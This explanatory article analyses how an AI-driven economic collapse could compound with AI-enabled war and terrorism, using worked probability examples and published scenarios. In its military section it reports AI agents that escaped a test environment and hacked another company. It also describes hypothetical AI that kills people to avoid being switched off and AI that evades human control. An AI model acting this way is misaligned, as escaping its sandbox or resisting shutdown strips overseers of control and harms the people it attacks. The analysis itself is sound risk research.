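# AI-driven economic collapse combined with war or terrorism that uses AI

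## Economic collapse, AI in war and terrorism, and what counts as a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could badly damage an economy and make war and terrorism more destructive. People who worry about both dangers at once imagine a sequence like this. Firms in a large economy replace workers with AI faster than those workers find other jobs. Households stop repaying their loans, and banks stop lending. Tax revenue falls, and the government can no longer pay its police and soldiers on time and loses control of parts of the country. Armed groups inside the country or rival states have capable AI and use it.

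AI has never caused an economic collapse that then led to war or terrorism using AI, though depressions, failed states and armies with AI have all existed.

An AI-driven economic collapse is a deep and lasting fall in most people's incomes, or a breakdown of finance and trade, with AI as a main cause. It is unclear whether such a collapse would make violence that uses AI more likely or more harmful, or whether fast progress in AI would raise both dangers independently. The question is hard to answer partly because economists, political scientists and archaeologists use the word "collapse" to mean different things.

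### Recession, depression and the 1930s

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, dates recessions in the United States. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme reading on one of these criteria can make up for a weak one on another, so the plunge of early 2020 counted as a recession even though it lasted only two months.

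"Depression" has no official definition, but most analysts use it to mean a fall of more than 10% in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), according to *Recession*, an International Monetary Fund explainer (Claessens and Kose, 2019). A typical recession lowers GDP by about 2% and lasts about a year. The US recession of 2007–09 lowered it by 3.7% over 18 months. Finland's GDP fell by about 14% in the early 1990s, in one of the few depressions in a rich country since 1960.

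The usual benchmark for an economic collapse is the Great Depression in the United States. Output fell 29% between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment rose from about 4% to a peak of 25%. Those figures come from *How Bad Was the Great Depression?*, a talk by the economist David Wheelock at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Consumer prices fell by a quarter. About 7,000 banks failed, nearly a third of the banking system, and the federal government did not yet insure deposits.

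Even a 25% unemployment rate understates the loss of work. When a gas company closed the West Virginia plant that one of Wheelock's grandfathers managed, it kept him on as a part-time night watchman, so he did not count as unemployed. If AI took over a large share of skilled work, many people might end up in his position, and the unemployment rate would not include them either.

GDP could mislead more seriously if AI produces what workers used to produce. Output can then hold steady or rise while most people's incomes fall, so the collapse might never show up as a depression in GDP. The NBER's committee would probably notice a problem, since it also follows employment and personal income before government transfers, but it would have to weigh those against healthy production. The committee also dates the end of a recession from when the economy starts growing again, not from when it regains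 its earlier level, so a "lasting" fall in incomes can continue for years afterward. The 2007–09 recession officially ended in June 2009, but US payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014.

### Failed states and collapsed societies

The US government kept control of its territory throughout the Great Depression, even though output fell by nearly a third. An economic loss of that size therefore need not cause state failure.

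Rotberg (2016), in *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States*, grades states by how well they deliver "political goods", the things citizens expect of a government. Security comes first, followed by courts and enforceable law, political freedom, and then health care, schools, roads and a working currency. Strong states do well across the list and weak states on some of it. In a failed state, violence against the government goes on year after year, official power may reach little further than the capital, and people turn to warlords for protection. Rotberg suggests gauging failure by how much of the country the government really controls, "especially after dark". *Disorder in the Ranks* (Rotberg, 2009) gives a shorter test, which defines a failed state as one that delivers very few political goods and has lost its monopoly on violence. Rotberg keeps "collapsed" for places with no government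 at all, and gives Somalia as the example.

In this account, failing states lose state capacity, which is a government's ability to tax, police, guard its weapons and deliver services. Rotberg treats falling GDP as an indicator of state failure, not a cause of it. In many of his cases, rulers loot the treasury and prey on part of the population, and ruin and rebellion follow. This fits poorly with any chain of events that begins with an economic shock. But he does suggest one way that poverty could feed violence, since failed states have no safety nets and their destitute become "fodder for anyone who can offer food and a cause". His main examples, among them Zaire, Sierra Leone, Liberia and Sudan, were poor countries with bitter communal conflicts, so they offer little evidence about how a rich state that relies on AI might fail.

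Societal collapse is broader than state failure, and scholars disagree about what a society must lose to count as collapsed. Joseph Tainter defined collapse in 1988 as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). Luke Kemp's definition adds losses in population density and in the energy a society captures (quoted in Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* from his book of the same name).

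Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, object that definitions based on lost hierarchy would count the end of the colonial empires as a collapse, although most people welcome it. They instead say a society collapses when it loses the capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, including at least water, food and security, and the loss is hard to reverse. Under this definition, whether the classic Maya collapsed depends on whether the missing population died or moved away to something better. This definition is more useful for an AI-driven collapse because an economy could keep its data centres, energy use and hierarchy while most people were unable to buy food.

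### Collapse because AI works, or because it disappoints

An "AI-driven" economic collapse could have either of two nearly opposite causes. One is that AI does people's work well and firms stop paying them to do it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that competition pushes companies to automate labour even where the result could be mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems.

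Heavy spending on AI could also end in a bust if the technology disappoints. Investors and lenders pay for chips and data centres because they expect profits. If those profits do not arrive, share prices could fall and borrowers could be unable to meet their debts. Claessens and Kose describe the general pattern, which is much older than AI. Asset prices and credit rise quickly, firms and households take on too much debt, and then they cut investment and consumption.

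If the economy collapses because AI succeeds, total output may be high, and a government that can still tax the owners of AI has money to redistribute. But capable AI is also cheap and widely available, including to armed groups. If the economy collapses because AI investment goes bust, the wealth that investors counted on is gone and developers may stop training new models. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run existing open-weight models, whose files are public.

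A mixed case is also possible, in which AI is good enough to replace a call centre's staff but earns too little to repay the people who financed it.

### Military AI, terrorism and war

Military AI is AI that armed forces use to prepare for war or to fight it. Rebels and terrorists can use much of the same technology. The main violent uses are these:

- Target selection and decision support: software sifts drone footage, intercepted messages and other data, and suggests to commanders what to strike. The US military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, started with drone footage.
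- Autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that accidents between automated forces could get out of hand before anyone had time to intervene.
- Cyberattack, in which AI finds weaknesses in software and breaks in. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face after escaping a test environment, as ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported.
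- Propaganda, which AI can write persuasively and in bulk. Governments can also turn AI to censorship and surveillance.
- Help with planning an attack, or with making biological or chemical weapons. What matters here is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI compared with using other tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues were writing in 2023, when much of this was a forecast. Their best evidence on weapons was a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These designs were still far from being weapons, since someone would have to make the substances and spread them. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence of ability because the agents broke into another company, but it isn't evidence of hostile use because OpenAI had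 deliberately removed safeguards to test its models' limits. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about whether out-of-control AI could ever cause society-wide harm, and some found the warnings too vague to assess.

Terrorism has no single agreed definition. Most definitions describe violence, or the threat of it, by people who are not acting as a state's armed forces, mainly against civilians, to frighten a wider public for a political, religious or ideological purpose. A clear example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 13 people and injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Terrorists were able to use a chemical weapon there even though Japan was then one of the richest and most orderly countries in the world, so any claim that economic collapse adds to the danger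 has to compare the risk during a collapse with the risk that exists without one.

A civil war is sustained fighting inside one country between its government and an organised armed group. Researchers often reserve the term for conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A war between states is fought between the armed forces of two or more governments. Terrorism, civil war and war between states overlap in practice, since rebels bomb markets and governments arm terrorists abroad. The distinction still matters because an economic collapse would affect each of them differently. A terrorist cell can operate with a handful of people and a gap in policing. A rebel army needs thousands of recruits and territory to hold, and a rival government needs a reason to attack.

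### Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation significantly at the global scale, whether or not humanity later recovers. According to Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set a rough threshold of about 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year. If it fell by a tenth for two years, the loss would pass the financial threshold, even after adjusting for inflation since the book appeared in 2008, so an AI-driven depression could be a global catastrophe without any war or terrorism.

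An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The same US statute uses "existential risk" for extinction alone, but philosophers generally use the wider sense. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) includes "unrecovered collapse", in which people survive but never regain much of today's economic and technological ability. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* adds that humanity must eventually go extinct, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only when it comes early. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* excludes even a world war fought with conventional weapons, classing it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

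To explain why the line belongs there and not at some very large number of deaths, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third also takes away all the generations that might have followed. He thought most people would see it the other way around. A reader can reject his valuation and still need the distinction, because killing everyone would take different causes from killing 99%.

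Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the logic. Global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. They add a third possible end state, permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost for good any real influence over where civilisation goes. For the outcomes that pass through a catastrophe, they write the probability as a product:

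P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. If, for illustration, p is 10% and Q is 99%, the probability of an existential outcome through the catastrophe is p × (1 − Q), or 0.1%. Evidence that hardship leads to conflict, or that AI helps attackers, mostly changes the estimate of p and barely changes that of Q. This product does not include gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, which needs a separate term.

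There are physical reasons to think Q is high for extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes how his team looked for ways AI could kill everyone. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely not do it. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team could not rule out two routes. One was a combination of engineered pathogens, and the other was the mass production of extremely strong greenhouse gases. It judged that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had broken down.

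In a depression followed by a war, nobody is trying to cause human extinction. Armies and terrorists mostly want something from the survivors, and a cult like Aum Shinrikyo is the rare exception. However, Vermeer's article considers each threat separately, so it does not settle what a pandemic would do to people already short of food, medicine and government. Rodriguez, in work funded by the Forethought Foundation, treats whether a collapse would lead to extinction as a separate research question from how likely the collapse is.

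Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war. He therefore asks anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would not occur.

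## How one risk makes another more likely or more harmful

People may fail to recover from one disaster because another arrives before they have finished dealing with it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the dangers of AI to "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another", and suggest that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. But two disasters can also strike in the same decade by chance, or because something else brought on both. An economic collapse and violence that uses AI could be related in five ways:

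- Common cause: one development raises both risks. An AI system that writes software unaided puts programmers out of work, and it also helps criminals find flaws in a hospital's computers. Neither effect causes the other.
- Triggering: one event brings on the other. A bankrupt government stops paying its soldiers, and some of them sell their drones and targeting software to a militia.
- Greater severity: the violence would have happened anyway, but it does more damage. A week without electronic payments is a nuisance to a family with savings. A family that lost its wages the year before may be unable to buy food.
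- Weaker response: the authorities are slower to notice the attack and contain it. If a public health laboratory has closed for lack of money, weeks may pass before anyone identifies an engineered virus and isolates the sick.
- Slower recovery: the attack ends, but the government cannot borrow to replace wrecked power equipment, and the engineers who could install it have emigrated. How much would really survive to rebuild with is a separate question of evidence.

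A compounding risk is one that becomes more likely or more harmful because another has occurred. An economic collapse can make war or terrorism more likely by triggering it, and more harmful by increasing its severity, weakening the response or slowing recovery. If the collapse and the violence only share a cause, the violence is not a compounding risk, because it would have been just as likely and harmful without the collapse.

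Several of these effects would probably occur at once in a real emergency. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how damaged infrastructure can cut communications and make a response harder to coordinate, while economic losses leave too little money for repairs. Each risk can also worsen the other, as when a war damages the economy and the damaged economy makes the next round of fighting harder to stop.

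### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven economic collapse (C) in a given decade is 5%. The chance of AI-enabled mass violence (V) in the same decade is 4% without a collapse and 16% with one. On an arbitrary scale, a collapse alone costs 5, mass violence alone costs 10, and the two together cost 40. That gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
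|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse only | 0.05 × 0.84 = 4.2% | 5 | 0.21 |
| Violence only | 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8% | 10 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.8% | 40 | 0.32 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.91 |

The expected loss, which is the average over many such decades, is 0.91. The joint outcome happens in fewer than one decade in a hundred but accounts for 0.32 of the 0.91, or about 35%.

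Now suppose the two risks have nothing to do with each other. Violence has a 4% chance whether or not the economy collapses, and the losses simply add up, so both together cost 15. The chance of the joint outcome falls to 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2%, and the expected loss is:

(0.048 × 5) + (0.038 × 10) + (0.002 × 15) = 0.24 + 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.65

The interaction therefore raises the expected loss by 0.26, or 40%. Most of that increase comes from likelihood and severity rising together, because the larger loss then applies to an outcome that is four times as likely. The expected loss would rise by only 0.06, to 0.71, if a collapse made violence four times as likely but no worse, and by 0.05, to 0.70, if it made violence worse but no more likely.

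The result depends heavily on the chance of violence during a collapse. If that chance is q and the other inputs stay the same, the expected loss is 0.63 + 1.75q. If the chance falls from 16% to 8%, the expected loss is 0.77, and the joint outcome accounts for 21% of it. If the chance rises to 32%, the expected loss is 1.19, and the joint outcome accounts for 54%.

The overall chance of mass violence in this example is 3.8% + 0.8% = 4.6%, and more than four-fifths of that still comes from decades without an economic collapse. Someone who cared only about preventing attacks would have to do most of their work in those decades.

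### Why a common cause alone is only correlation

Mass violence could be four times as likely with a collapse as without one, even if collapses had no effect on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progresses very fast. If it does, the chance of a collapse is 25% and the chance of mass violence is 16%, and neither affects the other. If AI progresses slowly, there is no chance of a collapse and a 1.75% chance of mass violence. Overall, the chance of mass violence is then 16% with a collapse and 4% without one, because collapses happen only when AI progresses fast, which is also when violence is more likely.

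The overall chance of a collapse is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, as before. Every collapse happens when AI is progressing fast, so 16% of collapses coincide with mass violence. Among decades without a collapse, the chance of violence is:

((0.20 × 0.75 × 0.16) + (0.80 × 0.0175)) ÷ 0.95 = (0.024 + 0.014) ÷ 0.95 = 4%

These figures are the same as those in the worked example. Even with perfect records of a thousand such decades, counting collapses and attacks would not show whether collapses cause the extra violence or fast AI progress causes both. But the two explanations call for different policies. If collapses cause the extra violence, preventing them lowers the chance of mass violence from 4.6% to 4%. If fast AI progress causes both, preventing collapses leaves that chance at 4.6%. To find out which is true, researchers would need to compare places that have access to the same AI but whose economies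 have fared differently.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if losses simply add up, the expected total is the sum of the separate expected losses, whether or not the events are linked. Here that sum is (0.05 × 5) + (0.046 × 10) = 0.71, the same as if collapse and violence were independent with the same overall chances. But the common cause raises the chance of facing both at once from about 0.2% to 0.8%, which matters to a government with a single emergency fund. And if the two disasters do more damage together than apart, as they do when the joint loss is 40, the risk compounds through severity even though neither disaster triggers the other.

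### Risk factors

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measures an indirect danger by how much the total risk of existential catastrophe would fall if that danger disappeared. He explained this method in a 2020 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. A risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more probable. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that makes one less probable a security factor.

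Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over that period, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk over the century at one in six, so the reduction would be about one in sixty. That is far more than the entire risk from asteroids, even though a great-power war might not kill everyone by itself.

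The same test works on the illustrative numbers. Ruling out a collapse leaves only a 4% chance of a loss of 10, so the expected loss falls from 0.91 to 0.40, a reduction of 0.51. Ruling out mass violence leaves a 5% chance of a loss of 5, or 0.25, a reduction of 0.66. The two reductions add up to 1.17, more than the whole expected loss, because ruling out either event also prevents the joint outcome. Ord makes the same point about his own estimates. Risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not sum to the total and can't be used as shares for dividing a budget.

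Ord also calls the concept dangerous. Almost anything people already value, such as better schools, could count as a security factor, so people who set out to reduce catastrophic risk might end up doing general good works instead. An economist who wants to prevent mass layoffs for ordinary reasons could present the same policy as protection against terrorism. Calling a policy a security factor is of little use without some estimate of how much it would reduce the risk.

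Those estimates are weak. *A critique of The Precipice*, four readers' response to the book in which Ord set out these ideas, accepts his mathematics for combining risks but doubts the numbers he puts into it. They found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and forecasters get little feedback on events that have never happened. The four disagreed on whether an unreliable probability is better than none. Any figure for the chance of AI-enabled violence during a collapse has the same weakness, though the mathematics can still show which figures matter.

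### Ord's doubt about double catastrophes

Ord was sceptical of arguments that rely on two catastrophes happening together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He tried to find correlations strong enough to change this and mostly failed, though he invited others to try.

Ord considered how climate change could increase other existential risks. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that pandemic risk at about one in 10,000 per century, so the added risk is 0.05 × 9 × 0.0001, or about one in 22,000. He thought it more plausible that ordinary climate change would strain governments and raise the largest risks by perhaps a tenth. He estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, so raising it by a tenth would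 add one in 300.

A small proportional increase in a large risk can therefore matter far more than a large proportional increase in a small one. If Ord is right about how strain works, a long AI-driven slump that leaves governments distracted and short of money could add more danger than a complete collapse, because slumps are much more common.

### Collapse that removes a protection

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) had already described a link of the kind Ord was looking for. In its scenario, the world limits global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stops while greenhouse gases remain high, temperatures rise by about 2°C a decade, roughly ten times the rate in 2013.

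Everyone has a strong reason to keep spraying, so a halt seems unlikely in normal times, but a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy the ability to continue. The climate would then change too fast for survivors to know which crops to plant, just as the loss of fuel, fertiliser and trade forced them to go back to farming by hand.

How large a collapse it would take to stop the spraying depends on how many countries are doing it. If one country acts alone, its own economic collapse or a civil war could stop the programme, but other countries could step in and wind it down gradually. If many capable countries share the work, the collapse would have to be enormous. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been big enough. Researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable the sudden warming after spraying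 stops would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*.

The scenario affects the decision to start spraying. Baum argued in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* that whether climate engineering is a good idea depends partly on how likely some other catastrophe is. A policy that looks safe when only one danger is considered can be reckless when a second is taken into account.

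Much of the protection against misuse of AI also needs constant upkeep. AI companies watch for customers who try to build weapons, suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and security teams patch software. If a collapse bankrupts these organisations, the work stops, but copies of open-weight models stay on people's computers. The parallel with climate engineering is imperfect, because warming would resume by itself if the engineering stopped, whereas an attacker still has to decide to attack. Governments could take over the most important safeguards if they had the money and saw the need in time.

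### How the global system contributes

Ord mentioned that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk worried more than he did about indirect dangers. Several of them later helped to write Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues' (2025) *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. It argues that people who study catastrophes have concentrated too much on hazards, the events that set off the harm, and too little on the society that a hazard strikes. The framework has four parts:

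- Hazards can come from outside, as an asteroid does, or from human activity. Advanced AI is the second kind. Companies and governments build it because profit and rivalry reward them for doing so.
- Vulnerability is whatever determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces.
- Amplification is the process by which the damage outgrows the original event. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade ran to billions of dollars.
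- Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. The sudden warming after a halt to climate engineering is an example.

Vulnerability and amplification are easy to confuse. A country in which most banks use the same AI model to approve loans is vulnerable. If the model makes an error and the banks all stop lending in the same week, the bankruptcies that follow are amplification. People's reactions can also amplify the harm. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

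Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no single person understands. They borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Trade and shared technology work in much the same way. They help a region through a bad harvest or a local bank failure, so the years before a very large failure can look unusually stable.

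This account gives reasons to expect the risks to compound each other, but it does not measure this effect. Arnscheidt and colleagues say their framework is not a complete causal model and can hide how much more risk some companies and states create than others. They also say it works less well when hazards build slowly or trigger one another. An AI-driven collapse that leads to war would do both. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies a similar systems analysis to AI risks that accumulate gradually.

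### Polycrisis

Arnscheidt and colleagues use research on "polycrisis" to deal with crises that trigger one another, mainly work by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and their co-authors. These researchers define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects". Under this definition, crises that happen in the same year are a polycrisis only if they are causally connected. The word spread quickly among politicians and commentators, and Lawrence complains in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* that loose use of it hinders research.

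Their model separates slow stresses from fast triggers. Stresses gradually weaken whatever keeps a system stable, and a trigger then pushes the system into crisis. In the 2008 financial crisis, for example, risky mortgages and debts between banks had built up for years before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. Its failure would probably have done much less damage to a sounder banking system.

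AI could act as a slow stress, by lowering wages and raising household debt over years, or as a trigger, such as an AI-assisted attack that shut down a major bank. A crisis in one system can also become a stress in another, as when a depression cuts the tax revenue that pays for border guards. If AI acts mainly as a slow stress, researchers should see household debt rise and public finances worsen well before any violence, but if it acts mainly as a trigger, there may be little warning.

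In the model of Lawrence and his co-authors, several systems can share the same stress, so some of the crises in a polycrisis may have a common cause and little effect on each other. Calling an AI-driven depression and a war a polycrisis therefore doesn't specify which of them, if either, made the other worse.

Computer simulations can show how one risk might set off others if they are linked. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) modelled this for a network of global risks. The study started a single risk, prevented the rest from occurring on their own, and measured how long the cascade continued. Many cascades lasted a long time, though the chance that one was still running fell exponentially with time. The results of any such simulation depend on how strong its links are, and nobody has observed the link between an AI-driven collapse and AI-enabled violence.

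Most research on AI risk still examines one danger at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies each risk separately, by features such as intent and reach, but acknowledges that several could happen together as a polycrisis.

### Is a longer story always less probable?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suspected that stories in which several things go wrong appeal to people partly because they are easy to picture. Each added detail makes a story less probable, but people often find the more detailed version easier to believe, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

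In the worked example, the chance of both collapse and violence is 0.8%, which is lower than the 5% chance of collapse and the 4.6% chance of violence. The chance of both can't be higher than the chance of either one, whatever the inputs. If a scenario adds five details, such as the country, the year and the weapon, and each has an even chance of being right given the others, its probability falls to 0.8% ÷ 32, or one in 4,000, so a forecast that detailed is almost certainly wrong.

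The claim that a collapse raises the chance of violence compares the probability of violence given a collapse, 16%, with the probability given no collapse, 4%. It doesn't estimate how likely both are to happen, so it can be true however rare collapses are. Similarly, drunk driving makes a crash more likely, even though only some crashes involve drunk drivers.

The objection is also weaker against a broad class of scenarios than against a single one. Baum and colleagues call their double catastrophe a family of scenarios, because the collapse could have many causes and the spraying could stop in many ways. The probabilities of different routes to the same result add up, provided nobody counts a route twice. The general claim that collapses are dangerous may be right even if a particular scenario has the wrong country and weapon.

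Vivid stories can still distort the estimate of the conditional probability. Someone who has just read a vivid account of a starving country and its drone-armed militias might put the chance of violence during a collapse at 16% when the evidence supports only 6%. In the worked example, correcting this would lower the expected loss from 0.91 to about 0.74. Ord thought Wiblin might be right about the bias, but he warned that anyone who has read enough psychology can find a bias to dismiss any argument. It is better to check the estimate against what has happened to violence in past economic crises.

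### When one risk lowers another

A collapse could also make some kinds of AI-enabled violence less likely. It could deprive attackers of the money, electricity and internet access they need. A government that cannot pay its soldiers would struggle to invade a neighbour, and if investors stop paying for data centres, more capable models will arrive later. A small AI-assisted attack might also frighten governments into fixing a weakness before someone uses it to kill thousands.

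In a physical example from Baum and colleagues, smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet, so a nuclear winter during severe global warming would make average temperatures less extreme. But if the war also stopped the spraying of reflective particles used to limit warming, temperatures could drop quickly and then rise sharply once both the smoke and the particles had cleared.

Expected loss can rise even if a collapse makes mass violence less likely. Suppose a collapse lowers the chance of mass violence from 4% to 2%, but the two together still cause a loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.63 + (1.75 × 0.02), or about 0.67, which is slightly more than the 0.65 with no interaction. The chance of violence during a collapse would have to fall to about 1.1% for the two figures to be equal.

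The effect may also differ between kinds of violence. A collapse might double the chance of terrorism but halve the chance of an invasion. An analyst who counted both as "AI-enabled violence" could then conclude that the collapse had almost no effect.

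## Published models and scenarios in which the risks meet

A few researchers have tried to describe how economic, political and military harm from AI could feed into one another. Some have written stories set decades in the future, while others have written formulas or listed possible catastrophes. Most of these works pay little attention to unemployment, and mass job losses play a large part only in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University.

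### Gradual damage or one decisive event

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a single abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

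Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage over several years. None of them has to be superintelligent or have a plan to harm anyone. Fake videos erode trust in the news, automation puts people out of work, and criminals break into household devices. Societies gradually become less able to cope, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse they can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which tiny emissions add up to a dangerous total.

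An economic collapse matters much more under the accumulative hypothesis, in which ordinary shocks become fatal only once societies are weak. Anything that weakens societies then adds to the danger, including lost jobs and bankrupt governments. If a superintelligence could defeat even a rich and well-run society, a collapse beforehand would make little difference.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

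Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do. It unfolds roughly like this:

1. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs replace them, because AI systems do their own maintenance and improvement. Universal basic income falls short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
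2. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system. Automated sanctions and digital blockades are an everyday matter. AI trading systems react to one another so quickly that markets have become unstable.
3. Fabricated media and constant surveillance have worn away public trust. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids with growing skill.
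4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time, and billions of people lose electricity.
5. Financial markets collapse. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. States or armed groups attack out of desperation or opportunism, and may use AI weapons without any legal limits.

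In this story, job losses weaken the economy slowly over about fifteen years, and then the blackouts quickly bring down the markets. The economic crash in step 5 therefore results from an AI-enabled attack, and the wars in step 6 follow it, so economic damage and violence each contribute to the other.

### The steps with evidence and the steps without

The evidence for the scenario is strongest for single harms that have already begun. Kasirzadeh cites the phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece, Poland's use of spyware against activists, and the drug-design experiment that produced candidate nerve agents. Good research also supports the idea that failures spread. For example, when one power station fails, the extra load can knock out others.

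Kasirzadeh assumes the numbers in the economic part. She cites economists on automation and inequality, but does not derive the 40% figure from their work or show why new jobs would fail to appear. She also assumes that an attack on three continents succeeds, without saying who carries it out or why. She covers the step from riots to war in only a few sentences and cites no evidence for it. Blackouts and unrest at home might lead governments to attack a neighbour, but might also leave them unable to.

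The scenario also leaves unclear what the job losses contribute. Blackouts on three continents would probably crash the markets and bring people onto the streets even with full employment. To show that the risks compound, the scenario would need a comparison case in which the same attack strikes a society where people still have jobs and trust their government. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the fifteen years of economic damage made the outcome much worse or made little difference.

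Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but poor evidence that the world would fail to recover, since the US recession of 2020 lasted only two months. The least supported part of the argument is that the collapse would be permanent. If the world recovered, the scenario would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

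### How a small war could lead to a larger one

Kasirzadeh covers the spread of war in a few sentences, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines it in detail. Most research on AI and war is about conflict between great powers such as the United States and China. This paper covers all other wars: civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a weaker opponent.

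One paper starts from the assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk, and examines whether this is true. The alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. The paper divides the question into three hypotheses: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from AI systems that escape human control.

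For the first hypothesis, they follow a single war step by step:

P(great-power war) = conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

The conflict rate is how often wars occur that great powers could plausibly join. The involvement rate is the share of those wars in which great powers back opposing sides. The escalation rate is how often that involvement pushes them towards fighting each other directly, and the de-escalation rate is how often diplomacy or restraint stops them. Because the conflict rate is a frequency, the result is an expected number of great-power wars over some period, which is close to a probability only when it is small.

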